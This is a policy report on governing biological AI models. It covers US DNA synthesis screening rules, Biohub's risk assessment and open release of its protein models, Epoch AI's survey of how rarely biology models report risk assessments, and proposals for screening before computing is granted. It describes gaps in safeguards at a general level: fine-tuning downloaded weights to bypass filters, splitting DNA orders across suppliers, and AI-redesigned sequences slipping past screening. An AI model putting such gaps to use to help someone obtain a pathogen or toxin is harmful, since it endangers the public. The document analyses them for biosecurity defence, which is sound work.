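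Companies and institutes with no federal life-science money have even fewer obligations. The government strongly encourages them to set up similar oversight and warns that not doing so could hurt their chances of winning federal grants or contracts later. This might persuade a start-up that hopes to work with NIH, but it gives the government little influence over a company with private investors and its own GPUs. If a developer without federal life-science money uses donated computing, the donor's conditions could matter more than the federal research policy.

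### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

To turn a harmful AI design into a virus or toxin, someone would usually need DNA that carries the instructions. They could order the DNA from a company or make short pieces on a benchtop machine in their own laboratory.

Concern about the misuse of synthetic DNA goes back at least to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) recounts how DNA companies began using screening software voluntarily in the mid-2000s. In April 2024, OSTP made buying from suppliers that screen orders a condition of federal life-science funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. That system relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves, and the May 2025 order also called for replacing it.

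The White House released the new rules on 5 November 2026. According to CITI Program's summary, *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, recipients of federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines from suppliers on a public list. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of a genetic sequence), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

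The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that new benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. The rules take effect in stages until October 2027. As with the July policy, a violation can lead to a loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility.

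The government doesn't require a university team to have a specialist look at its protein model before training, but a supplier will have to screen the DNA the team orders to test the model's designs. Some AI designs may be hard to recognise because they differ from known pathogens or toxins. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

Experts broadly welcomed the policy but found several gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays scientists' comments to the journal *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford University saw real progress in the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would have enough money for the job. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that an attacker could order many short pieces from different companies and join them. Gronvall noted that older benchtop machines would remain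 in use and that scientists can alter DNA without making it from scratch.

The policy also leaves out customers with no federal funding. A supplier that also serves federally funded customers might screen everyone for convenience, but one that doesn't has little financial reason to screen. Several AI executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, signed a letter in June 2026 asking Congress to require screening. Major DNA companies have also supported a law covering the whole US market, and both chambers have bipartisan bills. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes this agreement as unusual but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles.

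## How Biohub assessed the risks of its 2026 protein models

In May 2026 Biohub published two protein models and a large protein database. Its own safety team had assessed them first, which no federal rule required. This is the best-documented case of a philanthropy that owns computing resources checking biological AI models for misuse. Biohub released the model weights openly, so its filters apply only to people who use the models on its own platform. The assessment also came late, because EvolutionaryScale appears to have trained the main model about a year before its team joined Biohub.

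### The models and the Atlas

ESMC is a protein language model that learned by filling in missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in billions of natural sequences. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* explains that this teaches a model biology because evolution mostly keeps changes compatible with what a protein does, so the patterns in the sequences contain information about structure and function.

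ESMFold2, which Biohub built on top of ESMC, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, alone or attached to other molecules such as DNA. The ESM Atlas is a searchable map of 6.8 billion proteins, with predicted structures for 1.1 billion of them.

Biohub (2026) also used ESMFold2 to design new binding proteins, or binders, for five targets in cancer and immunology, then tested them in the laboratory. Depending on the target, 36–88% of the compact designs and 15–29% of the antibody-based designs worked. The computer search took days. Because binders can also block useful processes, binder design is an obvious ability for a safety team to examine.

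The largest version of ESMC has 6 billion parameters and took 2.37e23 FLOP to train, according to Biohub's *ESMC*, the document that accompanies the weights. That is more than twice the 1e23 threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, a later version of EvolutionaryScale's post, gives 1.26e22 for all three sizes of the model, which is almost certainly a copying error. A standard estimate, six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (here, mostly single amino acids), gives about 2.2e23 for 6.2 trillion tokens.

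Under the assumptions used earlier, this run would take about 72 days on 96 H100s and cost roughly $500,000. The smallest year-long grant on the CZI cluster could therefore have supported about five such runs. An even share of Microsoft's 2025 credits through the NAIRR pilot would have covered one. Academic groups with donated computing can train models of this size if they have the data and the skill.

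### What the safety team did

Biohub's *A world model of protein biology*, the notes published with the code, describes a safety team that assesses models before release and develops safeguards where necessary. The team considers biosafety (mainly accidents) and biosecurity (deliberate misuse). It also looks at comparable open-source tools and consults outside experts.

The team assessed ESMC, ESMFold2, the Atlas and the system for designing binders. It also assessed a set of tools that break ESMC's internal activity into about 16,000 features, each described in plain language. Assessing each component makes sense because they suit different users. Someone who could not run a design program might still be able to search the Atlas.

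Before the release, Biohub also tested for "capability uplift for specific misuse-relevant functional tasks". Uplift means how much more a person could do with the model than without it. Biohub refers readers to an appendix of its preprint, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, for details. In the release notes, Biohub doesn't name the tasks, give scores or state what result would have stopped the release.

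Biohub says its risk assessments informed the decision to publish the weights, so the team presumably found the added risk acceptable. One possible reason is that the models did badly on the harmful tasks, which another team might change with further training. Another is that they did no better than tools anyone can already download, in which case keeping the weights private would have achieved little.

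The comparison with existing tools has some support from outside Biohub. In Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*, Sergey Ovchinnikov of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called ESMFold2's predictions of interacting proteins impressive but not all that surprising, and noted that other open-source models had also done well at this. A malicious user without access to ESMFold2 would therefore have had alternatives.

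However, Biohub advertises ESMFold2 as the most accurate model of its kind. The larger the improvement, the less reassuring it is that weaker tools were already available. If each new model is compared only with the last open one, developers could also release a long series of small improvements without anyone assessing their combined effect. Biohub says it continuously evaluates the overall impact of its releases, which could help it notice such a trend, but it could not take back weights that people had already downloaded.

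Biohub has not said who carried out the assessment. The preprint's authors include Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University. In *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Pannu argues for restricting the riskiest pathogen data, an estimated 1% of all biological data. Pannu may have worked on the safety tests, but the author list doesn't give individual roles.

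Biohub seems to have treated open release as the default. Asked about the decision in Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido, a vice president at Biohub and the preprint's first author, joked that "we didn't have to think too hard about open sourcing this", since Biohub is a non-profit that wants to cure disease. He also argued that shared tools would help the whole field move faster. His answer suggests that the safety team would have needed a good reason to recommend keeping a model private, though not that the team was careless.

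### Whether Biohub left out pathogen data

It is unclear whether the training data for either model excluded dangerous pathogens. Biohub trained ESMC on three large collections of protein sequences: UniRef, MGnify and data from the Joint Genome Institute. It describes how it grouped similar sequences and mixed the sources, but doesn't mention removing any pathogens. Biohub's *ESMFold2* names the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures that includes many viral proteins, and the AlphaFold database of predicted structures, and doesn't mention an exclusion either. These are short summaries, so the developers may have removed some pathogens without saying so.

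Excluding pathogens from ESMC's data would have been difficult. For the first million training steps, 64% of the data was metagenomic, which means it came from sequencing all the DNA in samples of soil, seawater and other environments. Scientists often don't know which organism a metagenomic sequence belongs to. A developer can remove human viruses from a well-labelled database by name. To remove them from metagenomic data, the developer would probably need to compare the sequences with known pathogens, and might miss unfamiliar ones.

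In 2024, EvolutionaryScale instead trained ESM3-open, a smaller open model, without viral proteins or proteins from a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. According to The Cognitive Revolution, work by the ESM and Evo teams showed that such exclusions greatly reduced performance on dangerous tasks while preserving useful abilities.

### Open weights and a filtered platform

Scientists can send sequences to Biohub's free online platform, or download the weights and run the models themselves.

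| | Biohub's platform | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the user needs | An internet connection and an account | A suitable GPU and some programming skill |
| Filter for controlled pathogens and toxins | Yes, with exceptions on request | No |
| Monitoring by Biohub | Biohub reserves the right | No |
| Further training on new data | Biohub sends users to the downloadable version | Yes, with sample code from Biohub |
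| Biohub's main sanction for misuse | Suspending or ending access | None that would disable the copy |

The platform's filter covers keywords and sequences that correspond to controlled pathogens and toxins. It should catch someone who pastes in the sequence of a well-known toxin. It may be less likely to catch a new design that has the same effect but a different sequence, which is also a problem for companies that screen DNA orders.

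A vaccine researcher who needs these sequences can apply for elevated access, which can take up to 30 days, but the researcher or an attacker could download the weights without applying.

The largest ESMC model can run on a single high-end gaming graphics card, since its weights take up about 12 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. ESMFold2 needs more equipment because it runs on top of ESMC, but many university laboratories could still run it. The platform's filters therefore mainly affect people who lack the hardware or the skill to run the models themselves.

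Further training also bypasses the filters. Biohub directs anyone who wants to customise ESMC to the downloadable version and provides a short program for doing so. This is useful to a laboratory that studies, say, one family of enzymes, but someone could use the same program to train ESMC on viral proteins, much as other researchers did with Evo 2.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends matching access to the level of risk, partly because managed access allows oversight of how people use a tool. Biohub's platform follows this approach, but publishing the weights is compatible with it only if Biohub judged them to be low-risk.

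Blocking some requests on the platform can make sense even if the weights are low-risk. A website that anyone can use in minutes probably attracts more casual misuse than a file that requires programming, and a filter is little burden for Biohub. Biohub would also be running the computation on its own machines, so it has legal and reputational reasons to avoid helping someone design a toxin.

### What the acceptable-use policy covers

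On paper, Biohub's acceptable-use policy covers both routes. Biohub counts models and datasets among its "Services", and the ESMC page forbids any use that the policy prohibits. The ban also covers combining the models' outputs with other tools or data for a prohibited purpose, so someone who designed a toxin on the platform and made it elsewhere would still violate the policy.

It is less clear whether Biohub could enforce these rules against someone who only downloaded a model. The code and weights carry the MIT licence, which lets people use, change, share and sell them for any purpose, mainly on the condition that they keep the copyright notice and licence text with any copies. Biohub could argue that a person accepted the policy as well as the licence, but a court might disagree, especially if that person had received the weights from a colleague and never seen the policy.

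Biohub would also have to find out about the misuse, and if the model ran on a private computer, Biohub would depend on someone else to report it. The policy invites people to report violations, but the email address it gives is the one for privacy matters.

The only sanctions in the policy are suspension and termination of access to Biohub's services, which would not affect someone who has a copy of the model. Many copies probably already exist. In late June 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, listed 273,996 downloads of ESMFold2 in the previous month. That figure can include repeat and automated downloads, so it overstates the number of people who downloaded the model.

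Another clause tells users not to "evaluate, benchmark, probe, or otherwise test" Biohub's services for purposes that could enable misuse or harm. Biohub probably wants to stop people from looking for gaps in the filters. But a biosecurity researcher who repeated the misuse tests and published the results might worry about breaking this rule, because a paper on what a model does well could also help an attacker. Biohub doesn't object to all outside testing, since it says it shares its research so that others can evaluate and reproduce it. An explicit exception for safety research would make it clear that researchers can run these tests.

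### When ESMC was trained, and on whose computers

EvolutionaryScale had almost certainly finished training ESMC by December 2024. In its instructions to users at the time, EvolutionaryScale called the largest version "esmc-6b-2024-12". Scientific American also dates the underlying language model to 2024, and Candido told Benchling that the team had built ESMC "about a year and a half ago". The team joined Biohub only in November 2025.

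EvolutionaryScale does not appear to have said which computers it used for ESMC. It trained an earlier model, ESM3, on a cluster of H100s called Andromeda, according to NVIDIA's *EvolutionaryScale Debuts With ESM3 Generative AI Model for Protein Design*, and may have used the same cluster for ESMC. ESMC can't have been one of the outside projects in CZI's 2025 call, because that call opened in January and excluded companies.

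Biohub's safety team therefore could not have influenced what ESMC learned. If the team had found in 2026 that some of the training data was too dangerous, Biohub would have had to restrict the model or pay to retrain it. EvolutionaryScale may have done its own assessment in 2024, but the safety paragraph now in its post is not evidence of one. That paragraph is about Biohub's team, so it must have been added later.

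When the team assessed the risks, it could still have changed how Biohub shared the model. In 2024, users had to apply for access to the largest version, which ran on EvolutionaryScale's servers. Customers who used ESMC models through Amazon had to accept EvolutionaryScale's *Cambrian Inference Clickthrough License Agreement*, which limited them to drug discovery and closely related work. People could download the weights of the medium-sized version, but only under a non-commercial licence, according to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esmc-600m-2024-12*. EvolutionaryScale probably chose these terms largely to protect its business, but they also gave it some control over who used its best model. Biohub permanently gave up that control when it published the weights.

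Biohub had a better chance to check ESMFold2 early. Candido said the team had built ESMFold2 and the other tools after ESMC, and Biohub credits both its own AI researchers and the former EvolutionaryScale team. So at least some of the work was probably done at Biohub, perhaps on its own cluster. The safety team could have reviewed the training plan or tested unfinished versions, but Biohub says only that it assessed ESMFold2 before release.

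Biohub also describes its safety team's job as assessing "our models and tools", which would not normally include a model that a university group trained on the cluster. CZI's 2025 call required grantees to get approval before releasing their work. Biohub could have the safety team handle those approvals in any future call, but it has not said whether it plans to.

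## How often developers of biology models report risk assessments

Few developers of biology models report an assessment like the one Biohub made before its May 2026 release. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, surveyed 1,196 models and found a documented risk assessment for only 2.5% of them. Most of the models with an assessment were general chatbots, and only about 1% of the other models had one. The survey doesn't appear to record who supplied the computing, so it can't show whether donated computing makes an assessment more or less likely.

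### How Epoch AI found and classified the models

David Atanasov, Niccolò Zanichelli and Jean-Stanislas Denain published the survey on 20 February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Publications* page. Sentinel Bio, a philanthropic funder that works to prevent biological disasters, commissioned it and paid for the data collection, though Epoch AI owns the dataset. A biosecurity funder may have some interest in a finding that safeguards are rare, but the team published its search terms, its definitions and the full instructions it gave AI models, so other researchers can check the method.

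The team searched two academic databases and a chemistry preprint site, which produced about 34,000 candidate papers. It used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check from each title and abstract whether the paper described a relevant model. The team kept papers marked "maybe" because missing a relevant paper seemed worse than reading an extra one. It also used AI for a second round of screening, based on the full text. The team downloaded 478 papers by hand and left out about 165 that it would have had to buy individually.

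Epoch AI then used Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to extract details from the remaining papers, including each model's size, training data and safeguards, and required exact quotations to support the answers. Researchers reviewed 72 "notable" models by hand. A model could count as notable if, for example, its paper had more than 100 citations or appeared in *Nature* or *Science*. For the other 1,124, Epoch AI relied on AI annotation.

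The researchers also checked every entry that reported a safeguard. This should have removed most false positives, but it would not have caught safeguards that Gemini overlooked in ordinary papers, so the true rates could be somewhat higher than the published ones.

Epoch AI counted three practices:

- A risk assessment is a formal process before the decision to release a model, such as working out who could misuse it and how, or consulting biosecurity experts.
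- A risk-related evaluation tests whether the model can do something dangerous, such as generate the sequence of a pathogen.
- A safeguard is a concrete measure to reduce harm, such as filtering outputs, restricting access or leaving dangerous sequences out of the training data.

A sentence saying that the benefits outweigh the risks does not count as any of these. The rule is strict but sensible, since anyone can write such a sentence without examining the model. However, a team could discuss misuse seriously, summarise the discussion in one such sentence, and appear in the results as having done nothing.

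### How chatbots raise the averages

The survey includes frontier chatbots, the most capable general models, because people use them for biology. The developers of three of these, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, all reported both risk assessments and evaluations. Epoch AI gives its results on risk mainly as rounded percentages, so the counts below are the whole numbers that fit them.

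| Practice | All 1,196 models | 22 frontier chatbots | 1,174 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 30 (2.5%) | 18 (82%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Risk-related evaluation | 28 (2.3%) | 19 (86%) | 9 (0.8%) |
| Any safeguard | 38 (3.2%) | 21 (95%) | 17 (1.4%) |

The chatbots make up less than 2% of the models but account for 60% of the risk assessments.

The chatbots have an even larger effect on the results for notable models, of which about 25 of 72 (35%) have safeguards. If all 22 chatbots are in this group, as seems likely, they account for 21 of the 25. That leaves four of the other 50 notable models, or 8%, with safeguards. Well-known biology models may have safeguards more often than obscure ones, but the difference is much smaller than one would expect from the 35% figure.

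Even the right-hand column includes some systems that are not biological AI models. Epoch AI mentions Google's AI Co-Scientist, a research assistant built on a chatbot, as one of the few systems outside the frontier group with similar safety practices.

Part of the gap probably exists because universities produce most of the publicly documented biology models, while large companies dominate frontier chatbots. A company with many millions of users can afford a biosecurity team, but a university group may consist of a professor and a few students.

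Outside groups sometimes test chatbots too. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had access to one unreleased frontier model for a week in April 2026. The developer turned off the filters on biological content so that SecureBio could measure what the model itself could do. The model scored higher than all the human experts on tests of expert knowledge. Few academic groups could arrange a similar test for a protein model, and most would have no staff to run it.

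The two groups also use different safeguards. Nearly all the chatbots with safeguards filter requests or answers during use, and 62% restrict access. Only one of the 17 other models with safeguards filters this way. About 11 use post-training safety techniques, such as teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests, and six exclude dangerous sequences from their training data. Data exclusion was evidently very uncommon in practice, despite the attention it gets in biosecurity debates.

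### How worrying the low rates are

Many of the models probably didn't need a formal risk assessment. Nearly half of those surveyed are for protein engineering or small-molecule design, and a model that predicts whether an enzyme stays stable at high temperatures would rarely justify consulting biosecurity experts. A low overall rate is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than a low rate among models of dangerous pathogens would be.

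Epoch AI doesn't publish the rate for each category, but it reports that developers of 38 models used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, and that only 12 models other than chatbots had a documented risk assessment. Even if all 12 were among those 38, more than two-thirds of the 38 would have had no documented assessment. Many of these projects probably help with vaccines or outbreak forecasts, but they also raise dual-use questions that a risk assessment should consider.

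Developers released the weights of about 23% of the models, or roughly 275. Even if all 30 risk assessments covered open-weight models, about nine in ten open-weight models would have had no assessment.

A missing assessment can also affect later models. Epoch AI found that 253 of the models were fine-tuned versions of existing ones. The most common starting point was ESM-2, an earlier relative of Biohub's ESMC, which was used for 58 of them. A developer who adapts a popular model may assume that the original team dealt with misuse, but the original team can't foresee every adaptation.

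Epoch AI removed the safeguard information from the public version of the dataset, probably to avoid giving attackers a list of unprotected models. Researchers with a legitimate interest can request the full version and could then calculate the rate for pathogen models directly.

### What the survey can't show

Epoch AI found risk assessments for 2.5% of models, but it counted only those reported in published papers. The share actually assessed could be higher, because a university committee could have reviewed a project, or a donor could have asked about its risks before giving it GPUs, without the paper mentioning it.

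The survey also covers little of what biotechnology and drug companies build for themselves, and Epoch AI says it has limited insight into this work. These companies may run more checks than universities, because they have lawyers and security staff, or fewer, because they don't plan to share the models.

It is hard to say whether the rates are improving. *Announcing our expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) described an earlier Epoch AI dataset of more than 360 models. The 2026 survey covers models released since September 2024 and adds new categories, so the increase to 1,196 models doesn't measure growth in the field. The survey is also almost ten months old and predates Biohub's release and the July 2026 federal policy.

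Epoch AI also did not judge whether the safeguards work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found that excluding viral proteins from pretraining data was moderately effective, but that further training with modest resources undid the effect. SecureBio publishes measurements of how well chatbots' biosecurity safeguards perform. A comparable measure for biology models would be more useful than another count of how many developers claim to have safeguards.

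Epoch AI's database records each model's developers and, where possible, how much computing went into its training. It has no field for who supplied that computing, which is the most important gap for studying donated computing. Training compute was known for only a small subset of models, and Epoch AI paid less attention to it than in its other work, partly because its researchers think data limits progress more than compute does. The known values run from 1e17 to 1e24 FLOP. The $20,000 in cloud credits discussed earlier would be enough to train many of the models in that range.

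Epoch AI could probably find out with little extra work whether models with donated computing have risk assessments more often than other models. Researchers usually thank their computing providers in the acknowledgements, and Gemini has already processed the papers, so Epoch AI might only need to add one question to Gemini's instructions.

### Six models and who supplied their computing

Until someone does that analysis, individual papers offer a few examples. For each of the six models below, a paper or a provider's announcement names the source of the computing. The models are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often recipients consider misuse.

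Four of them used computing from NVIDIA, Google or the NAIRR pilot:

- Evo 2 is a model of genomes from across the tree of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe how they built it at the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, with partners including NVIDIA.
- *ProtTrans* (2020) introduced an early family of protein language models. It credits Google's TensorFlow Research Cloud, the former name of the TPU Research Cloud, and two GPUs donated by NVIDIA.
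- *PROTECT* presents a model from the University of Kentucky that uses protein data to estimate the time on the body's internal clock. It credits the NAIRR pilot.
- *Nahual* (2026) presents a model of both language and atoms and thanks NVIDIA's computing teams. It is a borderline case, since much of the science of atoms has nothing to do with biology.

The other two used different providers and are included for comparison. *PlantCAD2* (Zhai, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of flowering-plant genomes. *OneProt* (2024) presents a protein model that combines several kinds of data.

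| Model | Computing provider | Amount stated | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | NVIDIA, through AWS's cloud | 2,048 H100s for the largest version; several months of training | Excluded some viruses and tested the effect |
| ProtTrans | Google, NVIDIA and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, among others | Two NVIDIA GPUs; no total for Google's chips | Not established |
| PROTECT | NAIRR pilot | None | Not established |
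| Nahual | NVIDIA | None | Not established |
| PlantCAD2 | Texas Advanced Computing Center, SCINet and MosaicML | 64 H100s for about 28 days for the largest version | None in the discussion or limitations |
| OneProt | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | None | Not established |

"Not established" means that the evidence for that model comes from its paper's acknowledgements, which show who provided the computing but not whether the rest of the paper discusses misuse.

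None of the six credits CZI's cluster.

Evo 2 is the most informative case because it used a very large amount of computing and has a documented safeguard. NVIDIA says it gave the scientists access to 2,000 H100s, or exactly 2,048 according to its technical account. Training lasted several months, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*. It is unclear whether Arc paid any of the cost.

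The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Training took about 2.2e24 FLOP, estimated the same way as for ESMC earlier. This is 22 times the 1e23 threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order and nearly twice what 96 H100s would supply in a year.

Epoch AI names Evo 2 among the few biology-specific models that reported risk assessments and evaluations. Brixi and colleagues excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, from the model's training data, then tested whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genomes of these viruses, and its scores did not correlate with how well mutated proteins from human viruses functioned.

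It is less clear whether NVIDIA had a role in the safeguard. Its staff co-wrote the paper, and its technical account lists the exclusion as a safety feature. But the researchers had already excluded the same viruses from the first version of Evo, so they probably didn't need a donor to suggest it. The team published the weights, code and training data. The paper appeared in *Nature* in March 2026, according to an editor's note on Stanford University's *Generative AI tool marks a milestone in biology* (2025).

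PlantCAD2 needed much less computing. Its largest version used about 43,000 GPU-hours, close to the biggest award on Harvard's Kempner cluster. Zhai and colleagues discuss technical limits, such as the length of DNA the model can read, but not misuse. The omission is understandable for a tool meant to improve crops, but the July 2026 federal policy covers harm to plants as well as people, and the paper suggests using the model to help design DNA that controls gene activity.

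Acknowledgements can also be ambiguous about which programme provided the computing. The Texas Advanced Computing Center supplies machines to the NAIRR pilot and to other programmes. Zhai and colleagues thank the centre without naming the pilot, so their project may not have had a NAIRR review. The acknowledgement in *PROTECT* is clearer because it gives an allocation number. It also lists NIH grants, so a federal funder had supported the team's research separately from the computing.

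*OneProt* includes a standard statement that its funders had no role in the study's design or the decision to publish. Journals often encourage such statements to reassure readers that sponsors didn't influence the results. A donor that wanted to approve models before release, as CZI did in its 2025 call, would have a role in that decision, and the paper would need to disclose it.

A small model can raise more serious misuse questions than any of the larger ones in the table. In *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale*, Dejean, Ferrell and colleagues (2026) trained models on viral proteins, including some from human pathogens. They argue that these models pose much less risk than Evo because the models analyse sequences and don't generate whole new ones. The argument is reasonable, but the paper doesn't describe a formal assessment, so under Epoch AI's rules it would probably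 count as acknowledging the risk without assessing it. The team designed the system to run on a single GPU, which many laboratories can buy. Laboratories that do so wouldn't need to apply for donated computing, so they would never see a misuse question on a donor's application form.

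## Arguments and proposals for screening before computing is granted

Screening questions on a grant form reach only the people who apply for a grant. Proponents usually argue that they are still worth asking because large training runs depend on a few providers, those providers can read the plan before training starts, and nobody can take back open weights once they are released. These are fairly good reasons to ask every biology applicant a few questions about data and purpose, but weaker reasons to concentrate screening on the biggest grants.

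### Large runs and small models

A run of 1e23 FLOP is too big for most university groups' own machines, and only a handful of programmes give away that much computing. However, no one appears to have published a count of the providers that host large biology runs, so the claim that there are few is plausible but untested. Some of the largest models also come from companies such as Google DeepMind, which doesn't need donated computing.

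A bigger problem is that the computing used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), compares two protein models. AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, took 1.38e23 FLOP to train, and RFdiffusion, which designs proteins that don't exist in nature, took 2.14e20. At the speed and price assumed earlier, training AlphaFold 3 would take about 97,000 GPU-hours and cost about $290,000, while training RFdiffusion would take about 150 GPU-hours and cost about $450. Rivera thinks protein design could have the greater potential for harm, yet only AlphaFold 3 exceeds the computing threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order.

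Some useful models need even less computing. GEMME, which predicts the effects of mutations, came tenth out of 72 models on a standard set of tests. A typical laptop can train it in minutes, according to Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*. Someone building a model like this would never need to apply for donated computing.

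Epoch AI argues that data limits progress more than computing does, and suspects this is even more true of abilities related to misuse. If so, the supplier of a sensitive dataset is better placed to prevent harm than the owner of a GPU cluster. A computing donor can still ask what data a team plans to train on, whatever the size of the grant.

A rejected applicant could also rent machines. Almost anyone could pay a $450 bill, and a well-funded laboratory could afford the $210,000 for a run of 1e23 FLOP. Screening would therefore do little to stop a determined attacker with money.

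Screening could do more for honest scientists who haven't thought about misuse. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), written for the US AI Safety Institute, warns that well-meaning developers may know little about biosecurity and have little incentive to assess their models. Such a scientist would probably rather change a release plan than give up a grant and pay for a cluster.

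### Reading the plan before training

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wants some models reviewed before anyone develops them. The researchers would weigh the risks and benefits and write a plan to reduce the risks. The funder and a committee of biosecurity and AI experts would examine the plan, and the committee could recommend changes or withhold approval. The federal dual-use rules that inspired this proposal covered only federally funded work, so the center suggests that private funders require the same review.

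An early review could save researchers from spending a year on a model that proves too dangerous to share. It may also be more practical than testing finished models, because hundreds exist and many come from small groups without the staff or money for tests. In December 2024, Curtis and colleagues knew of no biology model whose developers had evaluated its risks before training it. Epoch AI's later survey found documented risk assessments for only about 1% of models other than frontier chatbots, so a grant form might often be the first place anyone asks about a model's risks.

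Screening would be difficult because reviewers would have to judge a model by what its developers expect it to do. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* criticises existing dual-use rules for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, because people can interpret this so differently. But the paper uses the same phrase in its own definitions of sensitive data. These definitions need much more work before reviewers could apply them consistently, and the paper proposes that an expert board turn them into objective rules.

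Reviewers also need an unusual mix of skills, because a virologist may not know what a model can learn from a dataset and a machine-learning engineer may not recognise that the dataset is sensitive. The same paper argues that patrons shouldn't oversee the scientists they support, since patrons may not be objective about the risks. A foundation that gives away GPUs in the hope of curing disease is a patron in this sense. An outside panel could help with both problems, especially if several donors shared it.

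A cautious panel might also block useful medical research. Curtis and colleagues point out that cancer treatments target and destroy particular human cells, vaccine designers often stabilise viral proteins, and gene therapists modify viruses to reach chosen types of cell. All of these could look alarming in a short project summary. South Korea and the UK have approved a COVID-19 vaccine that uses computationally designed proteins, so the loss from discouraging such research could be large.

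Deadlines and appeals would reduce this risk. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* therefore recommends guaranteed response times and a right of appeal to a neutral body. A donor could adopt both without waiting for a law. It could also approve most of the difficult projects with conditions, instead of refusing them or approving them without limits.

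### Deciding about open weights early

The case for screening before computing is granted is strongest for models that will be released openly, because their weights can't be recalled. Leaving sensitive data out of an open model is only a partial safeguard, since others can partly undo the exclusion after release.

But this is mainly an argument for checking a model before release, when reviewers can see test results instead of guessing. CZI gave itself the power to do this in its 2025 call. The reason to start earlier is that by the end of a project, the researchers may have promised open weights to a journal or donor and spent all their money. A team that knows from the start that it may have to restrict access can budget for a hosted service, which lets people use the model without downloading it.

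Restricting access also hinders research. After Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 without its code, a group of researchers complained to the journal *Nature* that even the peer reviewers couldn't see the code. The public version accepted only ten submissions a day. According to Rivera, the group worried that other scientists would waste time rebuilding the model, as some had already done with AlphaFold 2. If other groups have the data and computing to copy a model, restricting it may therefore only delay open access.

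Many protein designers would rather concentrate on screening DNA orders, because a design on a computer can't hurt anyone until somebody makes it. Rivera agrees that this screening is essential but considers it late and imperfect. In one study, several popular screening programs missed more than 10% of dangerous sequences that AI had redesigned, though their developers have since updated them. Checking both requests for computing and DNA orders would be safer, provided the earlier check is cheap.

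### What protein designers want

Curtis and colleagues wrote their response on behalf of people associated with Rosetta Commons, a group of more than 100 laboratories that develop or use protein design software. David Baker founded the group in 2003 with former members of his laboratory. Its director, Jeffrey Gray, endorsed the response, but it isn't an official position of the group.

The response includes a survey of about 54 people, most of whom answered at a conference in Denmark in November 2024. Roughly half had come across at least one publication whose safety or security implications concerned them. Respondents were divided on whether such concerns can justify restricting access to protein design tools, and most didn't find the justifications they had seen credible. Some suspected companies of citing biosecurity to protect their commercial interests.

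The sample is small and mostly from Europe, and many respondents may use models without developing them. Still, a donor should take the distrust seriously, because scientists who suspect that a screening form is a pretext will probably give short, unhelpful answers. Publishing the screening criteria and the number of refusals would give them less reason for suspicion.

The response argues against using training compute as a measure of risk and asks for evidence-based restrictions that scientists help design. It also supports setting up frameworks or advisory bodies that help researchers consider dual-use risks before they develop a model, which it calls "particularly promising", and suggests that funders favour applicants who use them. This is close to screening before an award, although the researchers would receive help as well as scrutiny.

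Respondents were mostly confident that they could judge the safety and security implications of their own research. When asked how they had done so in practice, some described checking individual proteins for problems such as toxicity, but none gave an example of assessing an AI model. Confidence in judging individual proteins may not carry over to judging a model that can design thousands of them.

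### Tiers for pathogen data

Agreed categories of data could make a screening form less subjective. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter controls for data more likely to give a model dangerous abilities.

| Level | Kind of data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect people, animals or plants | Managed access |
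| 2 | Data on traits, such as host range, of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity |
| 3 | Data on traits, such as transmissibility, of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Data on enhanced variants of viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

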